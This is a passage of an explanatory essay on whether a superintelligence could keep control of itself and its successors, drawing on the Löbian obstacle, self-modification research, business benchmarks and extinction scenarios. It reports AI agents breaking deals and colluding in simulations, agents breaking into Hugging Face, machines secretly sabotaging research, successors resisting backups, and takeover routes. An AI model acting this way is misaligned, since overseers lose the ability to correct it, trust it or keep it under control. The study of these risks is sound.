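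Such a decline could start with a shortage of repair robots. Suppose a city has 1,000 of them, and each can do one job a day. The city's pipes and cables need 850 repairs a day, and a tenth of the robots break down each day, which adds 100 more. The robots can do all this work with 50 jobs to spare. Then a flood destroys 100 robots. The remaining 900 have 940 jobs to do, 850 on the pipes and cables and 90 on broken robots. If some of the 40 jobs left undone are robot repairs, even fewer robots will be working the next day, and the shortage will grow.

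A superintelligence would foresee this and repair the robots first, build more and keep spares, so in this respect Forster's Machine fails because it isn't very intelligent. A fault in the system that detects faults would be harder to deal with, because everything might appear to be fine. Somebody or something independent would have to notice the fault, and in the story people no longer can.

People seem to lose skills that machines take over. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to help find growths during bowel examinations. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced AI, but afterwards in only 22% of the patients they examined without it. Other changes at the clinics might explain part of the drop.

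A well-meaning machine might try to keep people in practice at inspecting it, but practice takes effort, and people might ask to be excused. In Forster's story, the authorities keep people weak on purpose by killing babies who seem likely to grow too strong. A well-meaning machine would never do that, but by giving everyone the comfort they asked for, it could still gradually leave no one able to inspect it independently.

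### AI systems that have managed things for months

No AI system has run anything like a world, but researchers have put language models in charge of smaller things. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, describes an experiment called GovSim in which five AI agents shared a simulated lake with 100 tonnes of fish. After each month's fishing, the remaining stock doubled, up to a maximum of 100 tonnes, so the agents could take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If they took 12 each, the stock would recover only to 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second, and they would empty the lake in the third.

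The agents could talk to one another between catches. Similar tests involved a shared pasture and a polluted river. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Piatti and colleagues found that most models couldn't work out how their actions would affect the group in the long run. The models did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody did the same. They all dated from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

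Vending-Bench is a more recent comparison. In the original version, from early 2025, every model failed badly in some runs. One agent decided that its business had closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

Vending-Bench 2, which followed later that year, is harder. The model starts with $500 and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs averages five runs for each model, and the best scores have risen quickly:

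| Model | Released | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |

Andon Labs reports that the best models now perform consistently through the whole year and are good at finding low prices. They still have plenty of room to improve. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, though that figure doesn't come from a person actually playing.

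Models with higher scores have not always behaved better. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors in one test. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price in the same competition and soon sold below it. In Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), the model was better aligned than several earlier Claude models but earned much less than Opus 4.7. One such case can't show that honesty generally reduces profit, but it does show that a model's bank balance is a poor measure of whether to trust it with a business.

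Real businesses have been harder for AI agents to run. In an early trial, an agent had $1,000 to run a kiosk in a newspaper's offices. The agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the trial ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models. After five months, just over $60,000 of its $100,000 budget remained, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports. The shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what it had spent on the AI. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

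Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that one employee was late to 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended dismissal, which it did only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for its own policies. In July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5, another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue".

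Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets models invent and run real businesses. All 15 businesses on its results page were losing money, and they had made 12 sales in total. New businesses often lose money at first, so this is weak evidence about how they would do in the long run. Newer models clearly fail less often in the simulation, but there isn't yet a comparable record of improvement in real shops.

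### Which limits would remain

Greater intelligence would probably prevent most of these business failures. People of ordinary ability can remember an attendance policy, and a superintelligence would surely see that five boats taking 12 tonnes each will empty a lake that can supply only 10 tonnes per boat.

But greater intelligence would not remove every limit. No mind could predict the pinball's path much beyond 12 bounces, detect a preference that somebody hasn't formed yet, or recover information that its instruments never recorded. Ashby's law would still apply to a machine with too few ways to respond. A superintelligence could build better instruments and prepare more responses, but neither would ever be perfect, so over a long enough period it would make some serious mistakes.

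A machine can make mistakes without losing control, because control requires only that its goals be attainable. A machine that can't predict an earthquake can still make sure that buildings are strong enough to survive one. The greater danger is putting one machine in charge of everything, because the same mistake could then happen everywhere at once. In the 1840s much of Ireland depended on a single variety of potato, and one disease destroyed most of the crop. A machine that understood its own limits would have a good reason to leave some cities with their own pumps and engineers, even if it could run the pumps better itself.

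## Whether a superintelligence could keep control of its successors

A superintelligence that looked after the world for centuries would eventually need successors, and like its own makers, it would have to build machines that shared its goals. If a successor pursued different goals, the superintelligence would lose control of the world even if its own goals were exactly right.

### Trusting something abler than yourself

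Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can hold entirely in his head from outside, and he doesn't have to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can alter her own mind. The usual theories of rational choice assume an agent like Alexei, but any real machine is in Emmy's position.

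Emmy decides what kind of successor to build, but once it is running, its far greater intelligence gives it power over her. She needs a successor that won't use that intelligence against her. Even a successor that is eager to help has to work out what Emmy wants, when she is less intelligent, easy to manipulate, and may describe the world in the wrong terms. A physician in 1600 might have left instructions to keep his patients' four humours in balance. A modern doctor who wanted to obey him would find no humours to balance, and would have to guess what he would have asked for if he had known more. A superintelligence's instructions could look just as confused to its successors.

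A machine can face this problem without deciding to build anything. Demski and Garrabrant also apply it to a machine that learns over time, because its later version will act on conclusions it hasn't yet reached. The problem can also arise inside a machine whose goal is to save the world, if the part it assigns to earning money has no goal except money.

### The Löbian obstacle

One cautious answer is to demand proof. Suppose that the machine running a city's water acts only after it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It then designs a successor with the same rule and the same axioms, but with a much better ability to find proofs. This sounds like the safest successor anyone could ask for. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that the most straightforward version of such a machine cannot approve it. The difficulty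 arises as follows:

1. The successor is abler than the machine, so the machine can't list everything it will do. It knows only that the successor will never act without a proof that the action is safe.
2. The machine must therefore prove that whenever such a proof exists, the action really is safe. In effect, it has to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion about safety.
3. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about any system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic. If the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.
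4. A machine that could prove this about every claim of safety could therefore prove every claim of safety, including the claim that it is safe to open the floodgates above a sleeping town. Its proofs would be worthless.
5. A machine whose proofs are worth something can trust its successor's proofs only about actions that it can prove safe itself, one at a time. This defeats the purpose of building an abler successor.

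The machine could approve a successor with weaker axioms, since a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is sound. But that successor would have to weaken the axioms again to approve its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that could approve close copies of themselves indefinitely. They called these "tiling" agents because the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

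They found technical ways round the obstacle but said that these only partly solved the underlying puzzle. Some later researchers stopped requiring certainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns, but only in the long run, to trust its own future probabilities. The procedure needs far more computing power than any real machine has.

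*Tiling Without Omniscience* discusses a more recent theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport. Under their assumptions, an agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to staying as it is. One assumption is that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real machine does. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to relax this assumption by letting the agent be slightly wrong about what its future self will choose. The error carries over into the result without growing, but unless it shrinks to zero as the agent learns, it remains a permanent obstacle.

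In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification. He hopes the same mathematics will show when people can justifiably trust an AI system and when it would interfere with human decisions.

The Löbian obstacle rules out one kind of certainty, but people manage without it. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still check how the surgeon's earlier patients did. A superintelligence could likewise test its successor and give it responsibility gradually. But the more changes it planned to make, the more confidence it would need in each. If each of 1,000 successive changes has an independent 99.9% chance of leaving the goal intact, the chance that all of them do is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that to 99% would require a chance of about 99.999% for each change. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need to run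 about 300,000 tests on each new version without a failure.

### Whether small errors grow

A machine would usually achieve less of its goal if it changed that goal, so it has a reason to keep it. Omohundro had made this argument informally, and Everitt and colleagues formalised it mathematically in 2016. They found that the option to modify itself is harmless to a perfectly rational agent if the agent foresees the consequences of changing itself and judges them by its present goal. For example, a machine that runs a city's water supply could make itself want to paint hydrants instead, but judging by its present goal, it would reject the change because many taps would run dry.

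"Perfectly rational" here describes an agent that always chooses the best available action and knows its environment perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied what happens if the agent falls slightly short of this. They found that a small error in its goals, its beliefs about the world or how much it values the future does limited damage that doesn't grow. But if the agent knows exactly what it wants and sometimes makes slightly worse choices than it could, the damage can grow exponentially.

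In their model, the agent earns between 0 and 1 points at each step and also chooses what kind of agent it will be at the next step. It values later points less. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a point is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later, 0.81 if it comes two steps later, and so on. An agent that earns a full point at every step for ever therefore has a total of

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

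Now suppose that the agent's choices at the start cost it at most ε = 0.01 of those 10 points, which is one part in a thousand. A loss that begins at step *t* has to be multiplied by γ^(*t*−1) to find out how much it matters at step 1. The agent can therefore accept a large loss if it is far enough away. Someone who arrives at step *t* and counts the points still to come from there could find that the agent has lost as much as

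min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is there because nobody can lose more than everything. With these numbers, the possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps:

| Step | Slightly worse choices | Slightly wrong goal | Slightly wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 23 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) | 0.2 | 1.65 |

In the wrong-goal column, the agent misjudges the value of each step by up to 0.01 points, and the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ). In the wrong-beliefs column, the probabilities it gives to what happens next are off by up to one percentage point. These losses stay the same because an agent that chooses perfectly preserves its slightly wrong goal, just as Everitt and colleagues' agent preserves a correct one.

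Tětek and colleagues use a chain of successors to show how the loss can become total. In this example, each of the first 66 earns a full point, and every later one earns nothing. The lost points are so far in the future that at step 1 they are worth slightly less than 0.01 in total, so the first agent counts as almost perfect. An agent that made equally small errors but could not modify itself would never fall more than 0.01 short of the best it could do.

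The limit also applies only to the average. An agent could choose a successor that fails completely in a situation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising, because the average loss is less than 0.01 points. If that situation arose, the agent would lose everything from then on.

In this model, slightly bad choices can eventually do 50 times as much damage as a tiny error in the goal, because the machine may choose a successor that no longer pursues the goal at all. Writers on AI, by contrast, usually treat misalignment as a greater danger than malfunction.

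How alarming this is depends on why the machine discounts the future. If people cared as little about step 67 as the first agent does, the loss would be only 0.01 and nobody would have reason to complain. But designers often use discounting because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and the people alive at step 67 will care about it as much as anyone cares about today. A machine that discounts less would decline more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the possible loss takes about 229 steps to grow tenfold instead of 22. The model doesn't specify how long a step lasts.

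These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. Their result also relies on several assumptions:

- The agent can turn itself into anything, at any step.
- Its errors never exceed a fixed size, but within that limit they can be as harmful as possible.
- Nobody outside can correct its goals, knowledge or behaviour.
- Changing itself brings no reward or penalty and has no direct effect on the world.
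- It earns a limited number of points per step, discounts the future at a constant rate and runs for ever.
- It is separate from its environment, like Alexei.

Makers could try to break some of these assumptions, for example by penalising self-modification or giving an outsider the power to reverse it. Tětek and colleagues suspect that more realistic models would show the same exponential pattern unless somebody could correct the machine, but they call this an intuition that needs checking. They also leave open whether a machine that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to change itself, though its reasoning about those errors would also contain errors.

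### Machines that rewrite their own goals

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, thinks that a superintelligence designed by people would eventually change its goal to one it had already achieved, and then stop acting.

Menezes gives the example of the sliding-blocks puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. The machine scores 100 points for solving the puzzle and loses one for every move. In this case it can solve the puzzle in two moves and score 98. But if it can reach its own scoring rule, it can replace the rule with one that always gives an infinite score, and then it has no reason to move another tile. Menezes adds that no protection would prevent this for long, since a superintelligence could find a way round anything a human designer could devise.

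This would be reassuring if the machine were trying to take over the world, but disastrous if it were already running it. The city's pumps would stop while the machine registered its goals as fully met.

The argument depends on which rule the machine uses to judge the rewrite. The rewrite is worth infinity under the new rule, but under the old one it is a wasted move that leaves the puzzle unsolved and the score at −1. Everitt and colleagues' perfectly rational agent uses the old rule, so it would solve the puzzle. Most parents would likewise refuse a pill that made them stop caring whether their children were fed, even though they would worry less.

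A real machine might not use the old rule. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, compare drug addiction to a spiral of mutually reinforcing changes to oneself, which some people enter by mistake and never want to leave. Training also rewards a machine for its score, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have focused more on how the scorer worked than on the exercise. Menezes has identified one way a superintelligence could fail, but he hasn't shown that every designed superintelligence must fail that way.

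He also considers a machine that starts an evolutionary process before it rewrites its goal. That process would favour machines that are good at persisting, and he thinks these machines would be dangerous. The harder it is for the original machine to rewrite its goal, the more time it has to start such a process. He therefore reaches the odd conclusion that protecting a machine's goal well makes the machine more dangerous.

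### Whether a machine would want a successor

If successors are so hard to control, a sensible machine might decide not to build any. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He thinks an improved machine would threaten the original for the same reasons that a superintelligence would threaten people.

Salib imagines a machine that its makers have trained to produce paper clips. If it copies its goal into a successor, it may create a rival, because machines that each get credit only for their own clips will compete for steel. Giving both machines a shared score doesn't solve the problem either. The original may have learned to value bending metal because bending earned it rewards in training, while the successor may discover that casting is faster and learn to value that instead. The makers would be pleased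 to get more clips, but the successor would be a disaster by the original machine's values.

Whether a machine would hesitate to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself and aligning the result. Salib expects machines to acquire them in that order. To see the danger, a machine needs only some understanding of its own goals, which it also needs to improve itself. Aligning an improved machine should come last because there are probably many more ways to build a capable machine than to build one that is also aligned. He therefore predicted in 2024 that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the machines could influence it. If aligning a successor turned out to be easier than building one, there would be no pause, but he thinks people would then be able to align machines too.

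*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* goes further and argues that a rapid takeoff by a misaligned machine is impossible if no machine can solve alignment. That is too strong, because understanding a danger doesn't always stop someone from creating it. People are already building machines that they don't know how to align reliably.

Some readers of Salib's paper replied that a machine could improve itself without much risk by moving to faster chips, or by making temporary copies and deleting them after each task. It could also make one small change at a time, test the result and restore a backup if something went wrong. Salib agrees that some changes are safer than others, but he expects the safe ones to produce smaller improvements. He also points out that a successor whose goals had changed would not want anyone to restore the old version. A backup is therefore useful only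 if somebody else controls it and notices the change in time.

Some evidence suggests that successors can inherit more than Salib's example implies. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists didn't mention owls. The preference generally didn't transfer when the two models had different starting points. Misaligned behaviour transferred in the same way, so a successor could inherit flaws that its predecessor hadn't detected in itself.

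More worryingly, a machine might solve the problem for itself without solving it for people. A successor's loyalty to the machine that built it doesn't help people if that machine has the wrong goals. A goal like "make as many paper clips as possible" is also probably easier to pass on intact than everything people care about, so the fear of successors might hold back a well-meaning machine for longer than a dangerous one. Salib would reply that modern machines don't have such tidy goals, because their goals are spread across billions of learned numbers.

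Yudkowsky and Soares think that machines able to improve themselves probably will, and that they will fix whatever they see as flaws in themselves. A machine with humanlike curiosity, for example, might replace that curiosity with an unemotional calculation of what information is worth. Most of their examples are of machines that start with the wrong goals, and a machine that truly cared about people would have a reason to keep caring. But if its makers had only partly succeeded in making it care, it could discard the part they got right.

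### What people already ask AI to build

Salib's argument concerns what a machine would choose, but at present people make the choice, and they are asking AI systems to help build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A later company post on measuring the pace of AI development reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026.

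Both figures come from Anthropic. Writing most of the code is different from deciding what to build, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic also acknowledges that it used its own models to rate how much Claude had led, so that figure depends partly on trusting Claude's ratings.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It adds that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

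Outside tests suggest that judgement is harder for these systems than engineering. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this would happen, and newer models may do better.

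This shows that machines' reluctance to build successors might not matter. A maker can reward a model for helping, replace one that refuses, or divide the work into tasks so small that no single task looks like building a successor. Salib could still be right about what machines would want, because nobody has given today's systems the choice.

### Caution under competition

Even a machine that could choose to wait, and fully understood the danger of building a successor, might have a reason to gamble. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it estimates a 70% chance that a successor of its own design would keep its goal. Waiting would be wise if it could safely stay in charge while it worked on the problem. But if it also estimates a 90% chance that its makers or a rival will soon replace it with something that has a different goal, waiting gives its own goal only a 10% chance of surviving.

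Salib thinks machines could avoid such a race more easily than people can. They might read one another's code to check that a promise was sincere, and at first there would be few of them to persuade. He also suggests they might secretly sabotage human research to stop people from building anything more capable. The behaviour of current systems only partly supports his view. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated in large numbers without permission, but Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors in a simulated vending business.

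A well-meaning superintelligence with no rivals would be in a much better position than its makers were. It could spend decades studying a successor before handing anything over, and it could leave the old version running to watch the new one, although a less capable watcher might miss a clever deception. If it replaced itself once every 50 years, it would need only 20 successors in 1,000 years. If each had a 99.9% chance of keeping its goal, the chance that all 20 did would be about 98%, provided that nothing they learned between replacements changed it. For a machine that had to replace itself every year to keep up with its rivals, the chance over the same 1,000 years would be 37%.

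## How loss of control could become collapse or extinction

The fourth premise of the argument from imperfect makers is that an uncorrected flaw in a superintelligence ends in existential catastrophe. But a machine that has escaped its makers, or built a successor with a different goal, may not yet have hurt anyone. Something more has to go wrong before people die out, lose their industry for good or lose their say over the future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an argument can move from a serious disaster to the end of humanity without anyone noticing, even though the end of humanity takes much more evidence to establish.

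### Three different endings

The three kinds of existential catastrophe differ in what survives:

| Outcome | Are people alive? | Do industry and institutions work? | Can people change their civilisation's course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | Possibly, if machines run them | No |
| Irreversible collapse | Yes | No, and they never recover | Perhaps, but with little to work with |
| Permanent disempowerment | Yes | Possibly | No, and they never will |

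Loss of control, collapse and extinction do not imply one another. If the world's power grids failed and nobody could ever repair them, most people might die while farmers in remote valleys survived. Machines might keep every factory and water main running after the last person had died. People might live to 100 in comfortable homes under a machine that never let them decide anything important.

It is hard to justify calling a collapse "irreversible" or "permanent". A region without electricity for 50 years may get it back in the 51st, so even a very long collapse doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that it is has to explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding. For recovery, Sienicki and Sienicki require only enough capacity for a viable human future, which need not include stock exchanges or smartphones.

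### What has to go wrong

For routes that pass through a disaster, Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain of events with roughly five links:

1. An AI system fails, or somebody uses it to do harm.
2. The harm spreads.
3. People try to stop it and fail.
4. The damage reaches the whole of civilisation.
5. The survivors can't preserve or rebuild what they need.

Some links may occur together, but each needs its own evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are good evidence for the first link and some evidence for the second, but the later links did not follow.

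In a world run by a single superintelligence, harm could spread in two ways. One is a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a flaw. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers that all ran its software. The other is a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. In the North American blackout of August 2003, a few power lines in Ohio failed and their load shifted to other lines, which failed in turn until about 50 million people had no electricity. Using different software in different places protects against common-mode failures. Stopping a cascade requires barriers, such as switches that cut one region's grid off from the next.

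A spreading failure can also weaken the response to it. In Ohio the grid operators' alarm software had stopped working, so they didn't realise how much trouble they were in. If the phones go down as well, repair crews can't find out where to go, and the phones stay down for longer. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society could keep its equipment and its experts and still be unable to get them where they are needed.

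Permanent disempowerment may not require a disaster at all, so anyone who estimates only the chain will leave out part of the risk. Let *p* be the probability of a civilisation-scale disaster, *q* the probability that humanity then avoids all three endings, and *r* the probability that it reaches one of them without such a disaster. The total risk is

*p* × (1 − *q*) + *r*

With invented values of 20% for *p*, 90% for *q* and 3% for *r*, the total is 5%, and more than half of it involves no disaster.

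The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar division in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), between decisive risks, which are sudden, overwhelming events, and accumulative risks, in which smaller harms wear down a society until a shock it would once have survived destroys it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as accumulative, and attributes it to many AI systems embedded in society rather than to a single one. Of the four routes that follow, a takeover is the most decisive. A war between machines could also be quick, but only after states had spent years handing over their defences. A breakdown of automated systems would be sudden too, after a long build-up of dependence, whereas gradual disempowerment might never have a decisive moment.

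### A deliberate takeover

In a takeover, a machine with the wrong goal gains so much power that nobody can stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that such a takeover would kill everyone. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) calls human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

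MIRI's case that such a machine would far outclass people rests partly on speed. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned the game from scratch and could beat any human player in three days. But it learned by playing millions of games against itself under fixed rules. A machine could not rehearse conquering the world that way, and it would have to plan with incomplete information about how billions of people would react.

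Yudkowsky and Soares think the machine would want the world's energy and materials for its own purposes, as a builder wants the ground under an anthill, and would have a reason to get rid of people who might build a rival.

Defeat is less certain to lead to death than the book's title suggests. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* counts people as defeated if AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain them, and two of those three outcomes leave people alive. A machine's goal could be wrong and still include a little concern for people. That might be enough to keep them alive, since leaving them somewhere to live might take only a tiny part of what the machine controlled. People would then be permanently disempowered instead of extinct.

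The process could also stop before a takeover. Testing might expose the machine's goal, or people might still be able to switch it off. Or, as Thorstad argues, a machine that wants some power may not want enough to disempower everyone. But if the takeover succeeded, the final step to collapse or extinction would need little further argument, because the machine would still be there to prevent recovery.

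### RAND's test

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. It published the study as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the work, explains it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American.

Vermeer, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

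The team examined three threats and reached a different conclusion about each:

- Nuclear war would be cataclysmic, but they found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with it.
- They could not determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves.
- Deliberately heating the planet could threaten extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although it was unclear what part AI would play.

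The team concluded that a machine would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without people. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely hard to carry out. He concludes that it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill everyone, but that people shouldn't give up its benefits to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe.

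*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to RAND by the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or roughly one in 8,000. A machine that took control similarly could cause extinction later, by any method and over any period. The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to the three threats RAND chose.

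This is a good reply to the idea that extinction has to happen all at once, but it supports disempowerment more directly than extinction. A machine that already controlled the world would need some further reason to kill people who could no longer threaten it. The Dutch regained their country after five years because foreign armies drove the occupiers out, but if a machine took over the whole world, there would be no foreign armies left to help.

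### Whether the machine could survive without people

A machine that killed everyone would lose the people who supply its electricity, make its chips and repair its equipment. AI Impacts therefore argues that a machine would not survive killing all humans in something like today's society. The processors that run AI systems last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires a long chain of specialised companies around the world, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in their engineers' heads.

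A superintelligence might work all this out. But if it killed everyone before trying, its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. If it practised first, people would be more likely to notice, since it is probably easier to spot a machine running its own chip factory than one lying about its goals.

AI Impacts assumes the machine has long-term goals and so needs to survive. A machine without such goals might not avoid destroying itself, but it would also have less reason to seek power.

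One reader objected that the argument overstates the obstacles because it never treats them as problems the machine would try to solve. For example, a machine might not need the electric grid if it could run salvaged chips on solar panels while its robots learned to make more. But panels and robots also break, and their spare parts come from the same long supply chains. The machine would have to learn to make replacements before the last salvaged parts wore out.

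*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that this will be possible within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

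Lee's doubts come partly from reporting on robots. Six years ago he wrote about a sidewalk delivery robot that worked well and seemed about to become common, but it still hasn't. He expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs and leave the rest to a person, who has to be on site, such as in a mine in Chile or a crawl space under a house. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. She expects AI systems to learn the unwritten knowledge of chip-making through training, or by reading textbooks and experimenting, because companies would profit from automating that work.

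Cotra would like to track how many people it takes to sustain AI systems. She guesses that today's systems need tens of millions. If the number fell to a few thousand, a machine might manage with a small group that it had coerced or persuaded.

A machine's dependence on human workers would give people only limited protection. A machine that needed 50 million workers would have no practical reason to spare the other 8 billion people, except to provide those workers with food and medicine and to train their replacements. Dependence also would not protect people from a malfunction, because a machine could break down without detecting that it was destroying itself.

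### War between machines

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. Some would leave survivors, and so would count as collapse instead of extinction. In one scenario, states automate their mines, farms and factories until they barely need to trade, which leaves them with less to lose from a war. They put fleets of drones in charge of their borders. To look tough in negotiations, leaders program the drones to attack whenever a rival crosses a fixed line. Eventually a rival does, the counterattack crosses another line, and the fighting spreads. Leaders who try to reverse the process look weak, and the machines keep fighting as the states' populations die.

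The danger comes from the way these machines' orders interact, so it remains even if every machine follows its orders perfectly. The flash crash of 2010 is evidence that automated systems can react to one another faster than people can follow. Sienicki and Sienicki add that automation may leave leaders with less time to check whether an attack is real.

Stock exchanges deal with this problem by halting all trading when prices fall too fast. Rival states could agree on a similar pause, or require a person to approve each escalation, but nobody has the authority to enforce such rules on both armies, so each state would worry that the other might cheat and strike first.

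The later steps have less support. RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons suggests that even an extremely destructive war would leave survivors. A war that wrecked power stations and chip factories would also tend to stop the machines fighting it, unless they could already keep running without people. This route is therefore more likely to end in collapse than in extinction. Whether the collapse was irreversible would depend on what the survivors could rebuild.

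### Failures that nobody can repair

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described another route, which he called a "correlated automation failure", in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Society comes to rely on so many automated systems that it could not recover if a large number failed together. Some of these systems have learned to seek influence, and they behave well only because doing so has helped them gain it so far. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack puts a few of them in circumstances they were not trained for, and they go wrong. Their failures make conditions even stranger for the rest, which start to fail as well.

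In his version, the systems that seek influence have less reason to cooperate once people can no longer recover, so misalignment causes part of the harm. Stix and colleagues describe a similar danger that doesn't require misalignment. They expect competition to lead society into a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it, such as an ordinary malfunction. Since nobody can rule out a malfunction, they think society would have to contain the danger indefinitely by restricting what AI systems may do, monitoring them closely and preparing emergency plans.

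Stix and colleagues don't estimate how likely any scenario is. Their theoretical argument makes some serious malfunction seem probable in the long run, but it doesn't show that the malfunction would be large enough to end a civilisation. Most of the services that CrowdStrike's update disrupted were running again within days, largely because technicians could restart the computers by hand. A similar fault in a machine that ran the world's water, power and food supplies would be far worse, especially if nobody still knew how to operate them manually.

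This route doesn't require the machine to have a motive for killing people or a way to survive without them, so two of the best reasons to doubt a deliberate takeover don't apply. But once the machines had stopped, they would not prevent anyone from rebuilding.

### Losing influence without a disaster

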